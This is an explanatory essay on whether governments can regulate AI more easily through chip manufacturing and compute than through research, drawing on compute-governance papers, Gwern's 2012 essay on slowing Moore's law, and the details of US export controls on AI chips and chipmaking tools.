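# Is It Easier to Regulate AI Chip Manufacturing Than AI Research?

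## What a government could regulate: chips, computing use and research

Governments that want to slow or steer advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could regulate the specialised chips that companies use to train and run AI systems, and the factories that make those chips. They could also regulate research into better methods for building AI systems. Many people who favour government control argue that chips are much easier to regulate, because a few companies make them in large, conspicuous factories, whereas a researcher needs only a computer and can send a result around the world in seconds.

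Some people want governments to be able to slow or stop AI development if it became dangerous, while others want to limit misuse or keep a rival country behind. In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) observe that states already use computing power to pursue several such goals, and argue that it is easier to govern than anything else that goes into AI. Their claim is only about feasibility. A government might control every AI chip and still fail to prevent the danger it had in mind if somebody found a way to produce that danger with few chips.

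### What goes into an AI system, and where a rule can act

Three technical inputs go into an AI system. Compute is the computing power that developers use to build or run it. Algorithms are the model's design, its learning procedure, and the code for both. Data is the text, images or measurements the model learns from. Many writers count talent, the people who combine the other three, as a fourth input.

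Developers need computing power, or compute, for training, which produces the model (a large file of numbers), and for inference, which is running the finished model, for example to answer a user's question. The size of a training run is its total FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. A chip's speed is the number of FLOP it performs per second. According to Heim and colleagues, the compute behind leading systems grew by a factor of 350 million over the thirteen years to 2024, and performance in many areas of AI improves predictably as training compute rises. Compute governance means using control over computing power, or knowledge of it, to regulate AI. Few policymakers would be interested in it if more compute did not predictably improve performance.

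A government can regulate AI at four points. It can regulate chip manufacturing, by licensing fabs (chip factories) or controlling the machines inside them. It can regulate sales, as the United States does when it requires a licence to export advanced chips to China. It can regulate use, typically with a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a developer must report, run tests or ask permission. Or it can restrict research directly, by forbidding people to carry out or publish certain kinds of work. The claim that chips are easy to regulate could refer to manufacturing, sales or use, which differ a good deal in practice. For example, a fab is easier to inspect than a training run, which happens in a building full of other computing.

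### The case for regulating compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for regulating compute, arguing that it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and has a concentrated supply chain.

Leading AI data centres are easy to detect because they are so large. The machines that train leading models contain tens of thousands of chips, draw dozens of megawatts and fill buildings as large as several football fields. Such a building can cost billions of dollars, and its owner needs permits and a large electricity connection. An algorithm leaves no comparable trace, since it can exist as a few pages of notes. A data centre could still be hidden, and Sastry and colleagues mention underground sites and sites inside other industrial plants, though they knew of no AI supercomputer hidden underground. They also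 point out that an outsider who finds a data centre cannot tell from this which models it hosts. The owner would have to monitor what customers do and report it.

Something is excludable if somebody can keep others from using it. AI chips are excludable because anyone who wants to run a calculation on one must own it or rent time on it, and whoever controls the chip can refuse access, if necessary by unplugging it. Two users also cannot use the same computing power at the same time. Published algorithms and data are much harder to withhold, since taking down a paper does not remove the copies people have already downloaded. A company can keep a method secret for a while, and leading AI companies have become more secretive, but that protection ends once the method is leaked or stolen.

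Chips are quantifiable because people can count them and each type has a known speed. US export rules use a measure called total processing performance, which is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs at most about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of roughly 15,800. To add up different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power. Even outsiders can make a fair count. *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from the research institute Epoch AI, draws on company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports, and most of its 90% confidence intervals span a factor of about two. That is precise enough to compare countries but much too imprecise to detect a few thousand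 missing chips. Talent has no such unit, and citation counts, the usual substitute, vary between fields and favour older researchers.

The concentrated supply chain strengthens the other properties, because a government needs the help of only a few firms to count chips or withhold them. New firms cannot easily replace these, since the most advanced lithography machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Sastry and colleagues scored the inputs and the finished model as follows.

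| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These scores are judgements, not measurements. Several of the nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, and *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary by Heim, Anderljung and two of their co-authors, calls it healthy for readers to suspect a bias towards AI developers for that reason.

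Algorithms and research are different things, which also complicates the choice between regulating chips and research. A law on research would act on people and on the companies, journals and conferences around them, so talent is a closer match for research than algorithms are, and talent scores in the middle for both detectability and excludability. Sastry and colleagues put the number of organisations developing AI at the frontier in the tens, so a government could probably find most of the people who do that work. They also hold that privacy and freedom of association and thought rightly limit any attempt to govern talent, which is an objection to the harm such control would do more than to its feasibility.

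Research depends partly on compute, because researchers test ideas by running them, often at scale. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), most of the computing that OpenAI devoted to research and development in 2024 went to research and experiments, not final training runs. A chip shortage would therefore also slow some research, but not all of it. The Transformer, the model design behind today's large language models, came out of work that used about as much data and compute as researchers already had.

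Sastry and colleagues concede that control over any fixed level of capability weakens each year because better methods (algorithmic progress) achieve the same capability with less compute, chips get cheaper, and developers can spread training over several sites, where it is harder to spot. They add that some dangerous specialised models may need little compute from the start, that buyers who lose access to chips will smuggle them, rent them or build their own, and that monitoring can endanger privacy and concentrate power.

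### Who makes AI chips and who owns them

The supply chain is still narrow in late 2026. It starts with the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on a chip. One installed at an Intel site weighs 165 tons. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026), ASML sold 17 EUV machines in the third quarter of 2026 for €4.1 billion, or about €240 million each, and expects orders for its lithography systems to exceed what it can build in both 2027 and 2028. A regulator could learn where new leading-edge chipmaking capacity would open by following a few dozen deliveries a year.

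Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which buys EUV machines from ASML, makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, whichever company designed them, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Its share of contract chipmaking across all kinds of chips is smaller, at 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 5.9% for Samsung and 5.4% for SMIC, the largest Chinese firm, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026).

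An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor. Without it, the processor runs far below its full speed. Three companies make almost all HBM. Counterpoint Research (2026) puts SK Hynix's share at 50%, Samsung's at 33% and Micron's at 18% for the second quarter of 2026 (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding). A year earlier SK Hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%, so shares can shift quickly among the three. TSMC then joins the memory to the processor in a step called advanced packaging.

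Nvidia designs chips, and other companies manufacture them. It accounted for about half of the roughly 20 million AI chips that the five largest designers had shipped by late 2025, and for over 66% of the world's AI computing capacity. Google came second, and it mostly keeps its chips for its own data centres. Huawei's Ascend chips made up about 6% of the chips in 2025. They come from a separate manufacturing chain because US export controls restrict Huawei's access to TSMC.

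The finished chips end up with a small number of owners. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total. Chinese companies together had just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That figure leaves out smuggled chips and any computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. Customs records show where the compute went rather than who owns it. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of all AI compute since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself.

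OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. A rule binding five or ten cloud companies would therefore affect both of these leading AI developers, along with many other customers.

### How large a training run is

A training run of 10^26 FLOP, the size at which a 2023 US executive order required developers to report, illustrates how detectable large runs are. An H100 chip has a theoretical peak of 990 trillion operations per second, but in practice chips spend much of their time idle while data arrives from memory or from other chips. A reasonable assumption for a well-run project is 40% of the peak, or about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second for each chip.

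- The run needs 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 seconds of work on a single chip, which is about 8,000 years.
- A developer who wants to finish in 100 days has 8.64 × 10^6 seconds.
- Dividing the one by the other gives about 29,000 chips.

Running 29,000 H100s would take about 40 megawatts, the consumption of some 30,000 American homes. A server with eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the chips need about 37 megawatts before cooling, storage and the network between servers. Alternatively, the maker rates an H100 at 700 watts, and Epoch AI estimates that a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, which gives about 41 megawatts. At the H100's launch price of $34,000, the chips alone would cost about $1 billion. These figures depend on the assumed efficiency, and at the 30% that Sastry and colleagues use in their own calculation, the developer would need 39,000 chips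 and about 50 megawatts.

To assemble that much computing, a newcomer would have to buy tens of thousands of chips from one of a few suppliers and ask a power company for as much electricity as a small town uses, and each step would leave records. A company that already has a large fleet would not need to take these steps. OpenAI had about 1.9 gigawatts of computing at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so the run in the example would take up about 2% of it. If the world total is near 20 million H100-equivalents, as Google's share implies, Chinese companies held about a million, and the run's 29,000 is about 3% of that. A satellite photograph can show the building, but not whether one chip in fifty inside is being used for a forbidden run. The arithmetic is therefore good evidence that a state could notice someone building the capacity, but weak evidence that it could notice a particular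 use of existing capacity.

The trace also shrinks over time. Nvidia's B200, released in 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as its A100 from 2020, so a run of the same size draws less power with each generation of chips, even without better algorithms.

### What makes a control tractable

A control is tractable if a government could make it work without imposing too great a burden. That depends on whether the government can find the activity, whether it can stop someone determined to continue, how long the control lasts, and how much it burdens people who pose no danger. The same rule can do well on some of these criteria and badly on others.

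Regulators have the most trouble finding parties that want to hide. Between states, this problem is called verification, or checking that the other party to an agreement is keeping it. Under almost any rule, regulators can easily find a company that files honest reports, so the useful test of a rule is what an inspector could learn about a company or country that files false ones.

A government's ability to deny others chips depends on where in the supply chain it acts and whether the few suppliers there cooperate. The United States cannot simply order ASML to stop selling; it needs the Dutch government. Denying new chips also doesn't affect existing ones. If every fab stopped making AI chips tomorrow, the millions already in data centres would keep working. The world's stock would stop growing at first, then lose value only slowly. For leading chips, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years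 between a chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it, even though newer chips were available to replace it.

How long a control lasts depends on how the other side can get around it. It may build its own fabs, find sellers in third countries, or learn to get the same result from fewer chips. A control that lasts five years may be useful for gaining time but nearly worthless for keeping a capability out of everyone's hands permanently.

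How much a limit on chip production would harm others depends heavily on where in the supply chain it applies. A limit on the output of advanced fabs would mostly affect products unrelated to AI. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, the four leading US designers of AI chips, used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge wafers in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), and much of the rest went into phones, personal computers and networking equipment. High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging go almost entirely to AI, so limiting those instead would spare phone makers. It would still affect many harmless users of AI. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

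A government may want only visibility, which means knowing who has chips and roughly what they do with them, rather than restriction, which means keeping chips, or some uses of them, from somebody. A register of AI chips, one of the ideas that Sastry and colleagues discuss, would provide visibility without restricting anyone. Cloud companies could provide more without reading their customers' data, since they already see how many chips a customer uses, of which type, when, and with how much internet traffic. Heim and colleagues note that such records can help distinguish training from inference, because a cluster that serves users needs a constant flow of traffic, while a training cluster mostly reads data stored locally. Hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features in or attached to a chip that report or limit its use, can serve either purpose. One design might report where a chip is,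 and another might cut the chip's performance when its licence expires.

Visibility usually costs less than restriction, and a government needs it to enforce a restriction that applies to some users but not others. But restriction can also reduce visibility. When a buyer can purchase chips openly, the purchase appears in the seller's records. If a government bans the sale and the buyer turns to a smuggler, chips become scarcer and more expensive for that buyer, but the government loses track of the ones that get through.

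## A 2012 proposal to slow AI by regulating chip factories

The case for controlling chips is older than the market for AI chips. In 2012 Gwern Branwen, an essayist who writes under a pseudonym, argued in *Slowing Moore's Law* that governments could delay one route to advanced AI by regulating the factories that make the fastest processors. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which for decades made computing power steadily cheaper. Gwern's argument has four steps:

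1. Some routes to advanced AI need far more computing power than anyone could afford in 2012.
2. Computing power will become cheap enough only if chipmakers keep opening more advanced fabs and selling their output in very large volumes.
3. Those fabs are few and extremely expensive, and many small ones could not replace them.
4. Governments can find and control such places, so they could slow Moore's law, and with it any kind of AI that depends on cheaper hardware.

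Gwern also considered targeting research into chips, rather than research into AI. If all chip research ended, engineers could cut costs somewhat further at existing fabs, and then progress would stop. If research continued without fabs, new designs would be nearly useless because people could make them only by hand, in small, expensive batches. He concentrated on fabs because almost all electronics depend on the output of a few of them.

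He asked only whether the plan was feasible and did not argue that anyone should carry it out. More expensive processors would hurt poor countries, and he accepted that slower economic growth causes deaths. He said he could not show that the benefits would justify these harms.

### Brain emulation and AI built from scratch

Gwern was thinking of whole brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain and simulating it on a computer in enough detail that it behaves like the original. The estimates he cited run from 10^18 operations per second, if simulating groups of neurons is enough, to 10^43, if the computer has to track single molecules. If the trends of the time continued, supercomputers would reach the first figure in 2019 and the second in 2111. AI built from scratch might need just as much computing power, or far less if somebody found efficient algorithms that evolution had missed.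 Slower progress in hardware would therefore make emulation less likely to arrive before AI built from scratch, while slower progress in software would make it more likely. Some people thought emulated minds were the more dangerous of the two, and a government that agreed would want to slow hardware.

The range is so wide that the first step of the argument is hard to use. About a thousand H100s, which now cost some $40 million, have a theoretical peak of 10^18 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. That matches the lower estimate, but nobody has emulated a human brain, so if that estimate is right, something other than hardware is holding emulation back. At the upper estimate, emulation may be out of reach for a century even without regulation. Regulating fabs would matter only if the true requirement lies between the two.

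After writing the essay, Gwern discovered that Berglas had already proposed limiting hardware to slow AI of every kind. In work from 2009 to 2012, Berglas argued that once the field came close to its goal, a small team of programmers anywhere could take the last step, and that stopping them would be like stopping the spread of knowledge. But nobody can make powerful processors in a garage, so Berglas proposed a moratorium on faster computers. He compared it to controlling plutonium and enriched uranium, which are much harder to make than the bomb itself. He also wanted to destroy existing powerful processors, which a rule on fabs would leave running. According to a note in *Slowing Moore's Law*, Berglas later stopped believing that anyone could restrict hardware effectively.

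### The rising price of a fab

Most of Gwern's evidence concerns the third step. He collected prices for leading fabs and later added newer ones. The prices in the table are not adjusted for inflation.

| Year | Price of a leading fab |
|---|---|
| 1998 | $1.5 billion |
| 2004 | $2 billion |
| 2007 | $3 billion |
| 2010 | $5 billion |
| 2012 | more than $9.3 billion (TSMC's Fab 15) |
| 2028 | more than $32 billion (TSMC's planned "1 nm" generation) |

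Engineers call this trend Moore's second law, or Rock's law, and in one version the cost of chipmaking tools doubles every four years. Actual prices have risen more slowly. Rock's law implied that a fab would cost $10 billion by 2003, but the actual cost that year was about $2 billion. The prices in the table doubled roughly every seven years, both from 1998 to 2010 and from 2010 to 2028. Gwern thought the cost of a leading fab, adjusted for inflation, might pass $100 billion in the 2020s or 2030s. At the slower rate it would do so around 2040, even without adjusting for inflation.

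The rising costs of fabs (chip factories) drive companies out of the market. Chipmakers name each generation of their technology after its smallest feature, in nanometres (nm). An industry chart that Gwern used shows about 20 manufacturers at the 130 nm generation but only 5 at 22/20 nm, the newest in 2012. Intel estimated that a company needed about $9 billion in yearly revenue to justify building a new fab.

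Gwern argued that regulating large fabs would slow progress even if companies switched to many small ones. Concentrating production saves a lot of money, because manufacturing costs fall as a factory's total output grows and its engineers learn from every batch. Small fabs would therefore make worse or more expensive chips. His notes describe a small fab that the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, had in Maryland around 2000. It started about 1,000 wafers a month and made chips with features of 500 to 1,000 nm. Intel's Pentium 4, released in 2000, had features of 180 nm. The comparison is only a rough guide to what a small fab can do, because the agency was mostly replacing old parts that commercial firms no longer wanted to make and was not trying to keep up.

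### What three accidents show

To find out how easily chip production could be held back, Gwern looked at accidents that had interrupted it. On 8 December 2010, a voltage drop cut the power at a Toshiba memory-chip plant in Japan for 0.07 seconds, and the plant needed two days to return to full output. Toshiba warned that its shipments of flash memory, the kind used in phones, might fall by as much as 20% over about two months, which an analyst at the research firm iSuppli estimated would be 7.5% of world shipments. Gwern took this as proof that progress is fragile. But his footnotes quote the same analyst as saying the effect on the year would be "nothing". An analyst at Barclays expected a loss of 3% to 5% of the following year's supply, while iSuppli expected world shipments to grow by 70%.

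In July 1993 a fire at a Sumitomo Chemical factory in Japan cut off 60% of the world's supply of a resin used to package chips (above 90% by another account). The average spot price of computer memory rose from $39 to $89 per megabyte in four weeks, partly because speculators bought up stocks. The shortage lasted until the end of 1995, but an industry analyst quoted in the essay attributed its length to causes other than the fire. The analyst said that a shortage was already developing before the fire and that chipmakers found plenty of substitutes for the resin within a week.

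The best of the three cases involves hard drives rather than chips. In October 2011, floods hit the centre of Thailand's hard drive industry, which made a quarter of the world's drives. Until then, the price of storage had halved about every year, a trend called Kryder's law. Gwern had bought a 1.5-terabyte drive for $51 in March 2011, or $34 per terabyte. At that rate, the price should have fallen to $17 per terabyte a year later, but the cheapest drive he could find cost $60 per terabyte, so he estimated that the floods had set prices back by two years.

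A reader objected at the time that the floods had interrupted production but not research, and saw no reason why prices should still be above the old trend in 2013, but they were. The storage company Backblaze's cost per gigabyte did not return to its September 2011 level until September 2013. It then fell more slowly than before, by 26% in the two years to January 2017 compared with 45% in the two years to January 2011. Even Gwern was too optimistic, predicting 79 gigabytes per dollar for August 2014 when buyers got 33. The floods can explain only part of this, because mergers in the same years reduced the industry to three manufacturers, which had less reason to undercut one another.

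An accident also differs from a rule because everybody, including the government, wants production back after a fire or a flood, and rivals gain by replacing the lost output. A rule could bind all the manufacturers at once, and no investor would put $10 billion into a fab whose output could not be sold legally. An enforced rule could therefore limit production for much longer than an accident. But companies can see a rule coming, so they have time to build up stocks, lobby against it or move abroad. Unlike an accident, a rule also gives them a reason to cheat. The three cases are decent evidence that buyers cannot quickly replace a lost factory, but weak evidence that governments could hold production down for decades against the owners' wishes.

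### Could anyone run a secret fab?

Gwern thought it very unlikely that somebody would build a secret fab if governments restricted them, because fabs are so large and need so many resources to build and run. One Intel site in New Mexico had 400,000 square feet of clean rooms. A fab can draw 55 to 65 megawatts and contain 40 miles of pipes for ultrapure water. To build its Fab 42, Intel brought in the world's largest land-based crane, in about 250 truckloads, and planned on 24,000 tons of steel reinforcing bars and 10.5 million hours of work.

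Gwern then compared chips with things that people do make illegally. Drug laboratories are numerous, but they are small and use simple methods, and chemists worked out the process for heroin more than a century ago. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made the nerve gas sarin, which was discovered in the 1930s, but when it tried to manufacture 1,000 assault rifles, it ended up with one working prototype. Secret producers make old and simple things. Counterfeit electronics are the exception, but they come from legal factories, some of which run an unreported extra shift.

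That exception matters more to a regulator than the hidden fab does. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists three ways to make AI chips secretly: a known fab could underreport its output, a known fab could install undeclared machines, or someone could build an undeclared fab. It proposes monitoring what fabs buy and what their suppliers sell, since extra chips need extra materials. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) agrees that building a whole chip supply chain in secret "appears very difficult". It also rates physical inspection of fabs, with cameras, stock audits and employee interviews, as highly feasible and possible within a year. All of this assumes that the host country lets inspectors in.

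Controlling fabs reliably would make the rest of an inspector's work easier. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out that if no new chip can leave monitored channels, inspectors need to search for hidden data centres only once, when the agreement starts. That would help a good deal, because Epoch AI knows who owns most of the world's leading AI chips but has traced only 15% of them to specific buildings.

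A state is more likely than a criminal to keep a chip factory secret. According to OODA Loop's *How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West*, a summary of a Reuters investigation, Chinese scientists completed a prototype of an advanced chipmaking machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen in early 2025. This is still some way from a secret fab, because the prototype fills most of a factory floor and a working fab needs many machines of many kinds.

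### Would chipmaking states agree?

Readers who debated the essay online objected on political grounds. One asked how anyone could get a worldwide agreement against better chips when countries had done so badly on carbon emissions. If some states banned better chips, others would see a chance to get ahead by making or importing them, and smugglers would supply customers in the countries with a ban.

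Gwern replied that stopping Moore's law should be easier than stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, which most people had expected to be impossible. Sixty-seven years after Hiroshima he counted only eight nuclear states, and those that joined late had crude bombs, far behind American and Russian designs. A country that wanted to continue Moore's law alone would have a harder task than copying an old weapon. It would have to improve on the best chips in the world every couple of years, without foreign suppliers for any of the hundreds of specialised steps. (Gwern added that no rogue state had built a hydrogen bomb, but North Korea announced a test of one in 2017.)

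The reader answered that the difficulty had never been physical. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty put no such limits on the five states that already had nuclear weapons, so the strongest military powers gained from it, and NATO's nuclear sharing gave several of their allies much of the benefit of having those weapons. A ban on better chips would immediately hurt every country that signed it, especially those that make chips.

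The objection is stronger than the reply. Gwern gave good reasons to think that a lone holdout would fall behind, but he gave the leading chipmaking states no reason to join, and a ban without them would achieve little. In the essay itself, he called China's acceptance of such a plan a remote possibility, because its government relies on economic growth and distrusts international agreements. He could treat that as a problem for later decades because in 2012 the leading fabs all seemed to be in the United States or allied countries, and the architect of Loongson, a Chinese processor, did not expect to catch up with Intel until around 2031.

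### From brain emulation to AI in general

Leading-edge chipmaking has become even more concentrated since then. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) refers to "a small handful of companies" and names TSMC, Intel, SMIC and Samsung. A lithography machine cost about $40 million in 2009, and ASML's EUV machines now cost about €240 million. Gwern expected both trends. But SMIC is Chinese, so a rule that only the United States and its allies adopted would no longer cover every important manufacturer.

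Deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data, changed the argument more than any change in fabs did, because AI built from scratch turned out to need enormous amounts of hardware. A limit on fabs, which Gwern thought would help such AI to arrive before brain emulation, would now slow it down. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, five American technology companies plan almost $700 billion of capital spending in 2026, most of it for AI, and the supply of chips is replacing electric power as the tightest limit on their growth. A modest cut in chip production would now affect AI companies much sooner than in 2024 and 2025, when power was usually the bottleneck and such a cut might have made little difference.

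A government would also have to limit the number of chips made. Gwern wanted to stop chips from getting better, which would have been enough if the chips of 2012 were too slow for advanced AI. AI developers now buy more chips as well as better ones, so global compute would keep growing under a freeze on chip technology as long as the fabs kept running. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists a cap on each fab's output as a possible measure, along with monitoring for new fabs, controlling EUV machines and silicon wafers, and shutting fabs down in a way that other countries could confirm from satellite images and electricity use.

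Some advocates of restricting AI in general no longer rely on chips alone. If Anyone Builds It's *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, which supports a halt to work on superintelligence, argues that states could find and monitor all the relevant facilities and prevent new ones. But it treats chips as one of three sources of progress, along with longer training runs and better algorithms, and concludes that a halt would mean stopping AI research and development entirely.

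A milder version appeared in 2026 in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Under its "Plan A", chip factories, their customers and data centres would all register with the government and accept inspections. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares this with American rules for the makers of addictive medicines such as Xanax, and argues that chip factories would be easier to regulate because there are fewer of them and larger companies own them. Its author guesses that the rules would make AI chips a few per cent more expensive. These points reasonably address worries about the burden on a country that wants the rules, but they don't answer the objection from 2012, because Plan A depends on a deal between the United States and China. Plan A's supporters expect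 governments to consider such a deal only once the danger is obvious, around 2028 or 2029.

People who debated *AI 2040* online disagreed about how much time a limit on chips would gain. One thought that heavy restrictions on the supply of compute could in many cases gain 15 to 30 years on their own, even if algorithms kept improving. Another thought that researchers who were free to share their results would probably find a learning algorithm efficient enough to run on modest hardware. That possibility had led Gwern to aim his proposal at brain emulation.

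## The US export controls on chips and chipmaking tools

Since October 2022, the United States has used the narrow supply chain for chips to keep advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, from China. These export controls are the largest real test of regulating AI hardware, though no government has adopted a plan like the one Gwern examined. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls. It requires companies to get a licence before they send certain goods to certain countries or buyers, and it can refuse to grant one.

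BIS issued the first rules on 7 October 2022. They required companies to get a licence to send China AI chips above a set performance, computers containing such chips, or certain chipmaking machines. Americans also needed a licence to help Chinese fabs make advanced chips. A later BIS rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), explains that the machines were included because a country that cannot buy advanced chips can still make its own.

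### Which chips need a licence

BIS rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its speed multiplied by bit length. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the exporter calculates TPP for every bit length the chip supports and uses the highest result. Nvidia's H100 runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so it scores about 15,800 either way, more than three times the threshold of 4,800. The company's A100, which was already two years old when the rules appeared, scores about 5,000.

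At first, a chip needed a licence only if it also exchanged data with other chips above a certain speed. Nvidia therefore designed chips for China with slower connections and sold them legally. BIS decided that these chips could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones, and it dropped the connection-speed test in October 2023, after Chinese companies had had a year to stock up.

With that test dropped, buyers could still get round the rule by buying many weaker chips, each scoring below 4,800. BIS wanted to lower the threshold to 1,600 without catching old chips and gaming chips, so it added a second measure called performance density. This is TPP divided by the area of the processor in square millimetres. A high density is a sign of modern, efficient manufacturing. The October 2023 thresholds for chips designed or marketed for data centres were as follows.

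| TPP | Performance density | Licence for China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Full licence, usually refused |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Full licence, usually refused |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Expedited licence |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Expedited licence |
| Lower values | Lower values | None |

A data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,000 needs a full licence if its processor measures 300 square millimetres, which gives a density of 6.7. If the processor measures 700 square millimetres, the density is 2.9 and anyone may export the chip freely. Putting several weak chips on one circuit board doesn't help the exporter, because the score is calculated for the whole board.

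In the same revision, BIS extended the licence requirement beyond China and Macau to 43 more countries, and to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate. For example, CSET expected BIS to refuse a licence to export an H100 to Alibaba's subsidiary in Saudi Arabia, but to approve one for the Saudi subsidiary of a French cloud company.

### How US law reaches goods made abroad

TSMC makes most AI chips in Taiwan, and many of them never pass through the United States. The controls still apply to them through the foreign direct product rules, under which the United States claims authority over certain foreign goods if the manufacturer used American technology, software or tools. This claim covers practically every advanced chip, because advanced fabs all depend on American machines and chip designers depend on American design software. A foreign company that ignored the rules would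 risk losing access to those machines and software.

In December 2024 BIS extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Chinese companies needed for the processors they designed themselves and which came mostly from South Korean firms. BIS also restricted more chipmaking machines. According to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), it added eight entries to the control list and revised eight others. A foreign machine could now fall under US law merely because it contained a chip that could not be made without American technology, and almost every modern machine contains one.

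The United States needed help from the Netherlands and Japan, home to ASML and Tokyo Electron, to restrict chipmaking tools in practice, although on paper it could act alone. No American company makes EUV machines, so American controls alone would not have kept them from China. American toolmakers compete with Japanese ones for many other steps in chipmaking, and under a rule that bound only American companies, they would have lost their Chinese customers to Tokyo Electron. The Dutch and Japanese governments also have direct power over the companies, their staff and their customs records, which BIS lacks. Both governments introduced their own controls in 2023, and the Netherlands had already kept ASML from shipping EUV machines to China.

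Chipmaking tools need regular maintenance and spare parts from their makers, so a government that stops this servicing can reduce the output of a fab that already has its equipment. Few other controls can affect existing capacity, but allied governments have been less willing to restrict servicing than to block new sales.

### Duties on fabs and packaging firms

A Chinese company can also design a chip and pay a foreign fab to make it. The rules cover this too. A Chinese designer that used American software needs a licence to send TSMC the design of a controlled chip, and if the designer has no licence, a fab that makes the chip may become part of the violation. But fabs had no technology for calculating a chip's TPP from the design file, so they mostly had to rely on what their customers told them.

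In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told fabs to investigate any order for a product with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains that a customer could avoid this check by ordering a die (a single piece of silicon) with slightly fewer transistors, then hiring another company to package it into a more powerful product. Two dies with 45 billion transistors each would not have made the fab suspicious, but together they make a product with 90 billion. Some dies with fewer than 50 billion transistors exceeded the performance threshold on their own. Contracts could also forbid the fab from studying its customer's design. BIS added that the risk was "not hypothetical", since Chinese buyers were already using shell companies.

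In January 2025 BIS therefore based the duty on facts that a fab can check for itself. A fab knows which manufacturing process it is using. It can also estimate the number of transistors by multiplying the die's area by the number that the process fits on a square millimetre. At 100 million per square millimetre, a die of 300 square millimetres has 30 billion. Under the new rule a fab or packaging firm had to presume that any processor made with a 16/14 nm process or a finer one was a controlled data-centre chip. It could overcome the presumption in three ways:

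- The US government had approved the designer. An "authorised" designer also qualified, which meant one from Taiwan or a listed friendly country that supplied information for the fab to report to BIS every quarter.
- The fab packaged the chip itself, outside China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and confirmed that the finished product had fewer than 30 billion transistors. (For products without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.)
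- An approved packaging firm did the packaging and confirmed the same.

The first lists named 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Tesla, and 24 approved packaging firms. Companies headquartered in China cannot join either list. Since April 2026, designers have counted as authorised only if they have applied for approval, and only for 180 days after applying. BIS gave the reporting duty to the fabs because the supply chain is concentrated there, and the few fabs that can make these chips could check a much larger number of designers and packaging firms.

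The duties applied worldwide only because the AI Diffusion Rule, issued the same month, required a licence for AI chips everywhere. BIS soon stopped enforcing that rule, but in November 2026 it gave the duties their own legal basis. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a fab or packaging firm now needs a licence to ship a controlled chip to any country if the designer is neither approved nor authorised. A low transistor count no longer helps avoid the licence requirement if the designer is from China, several dozen other restricted countries, or Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil.

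This rule is the closest the United States has come to regulating chip manufacturing itself. It still controls shipments, so a fab may make the chip but may not deliver it. It also doesn't apply to a chip that a fab in Arizona makes for a data centre in Texas.

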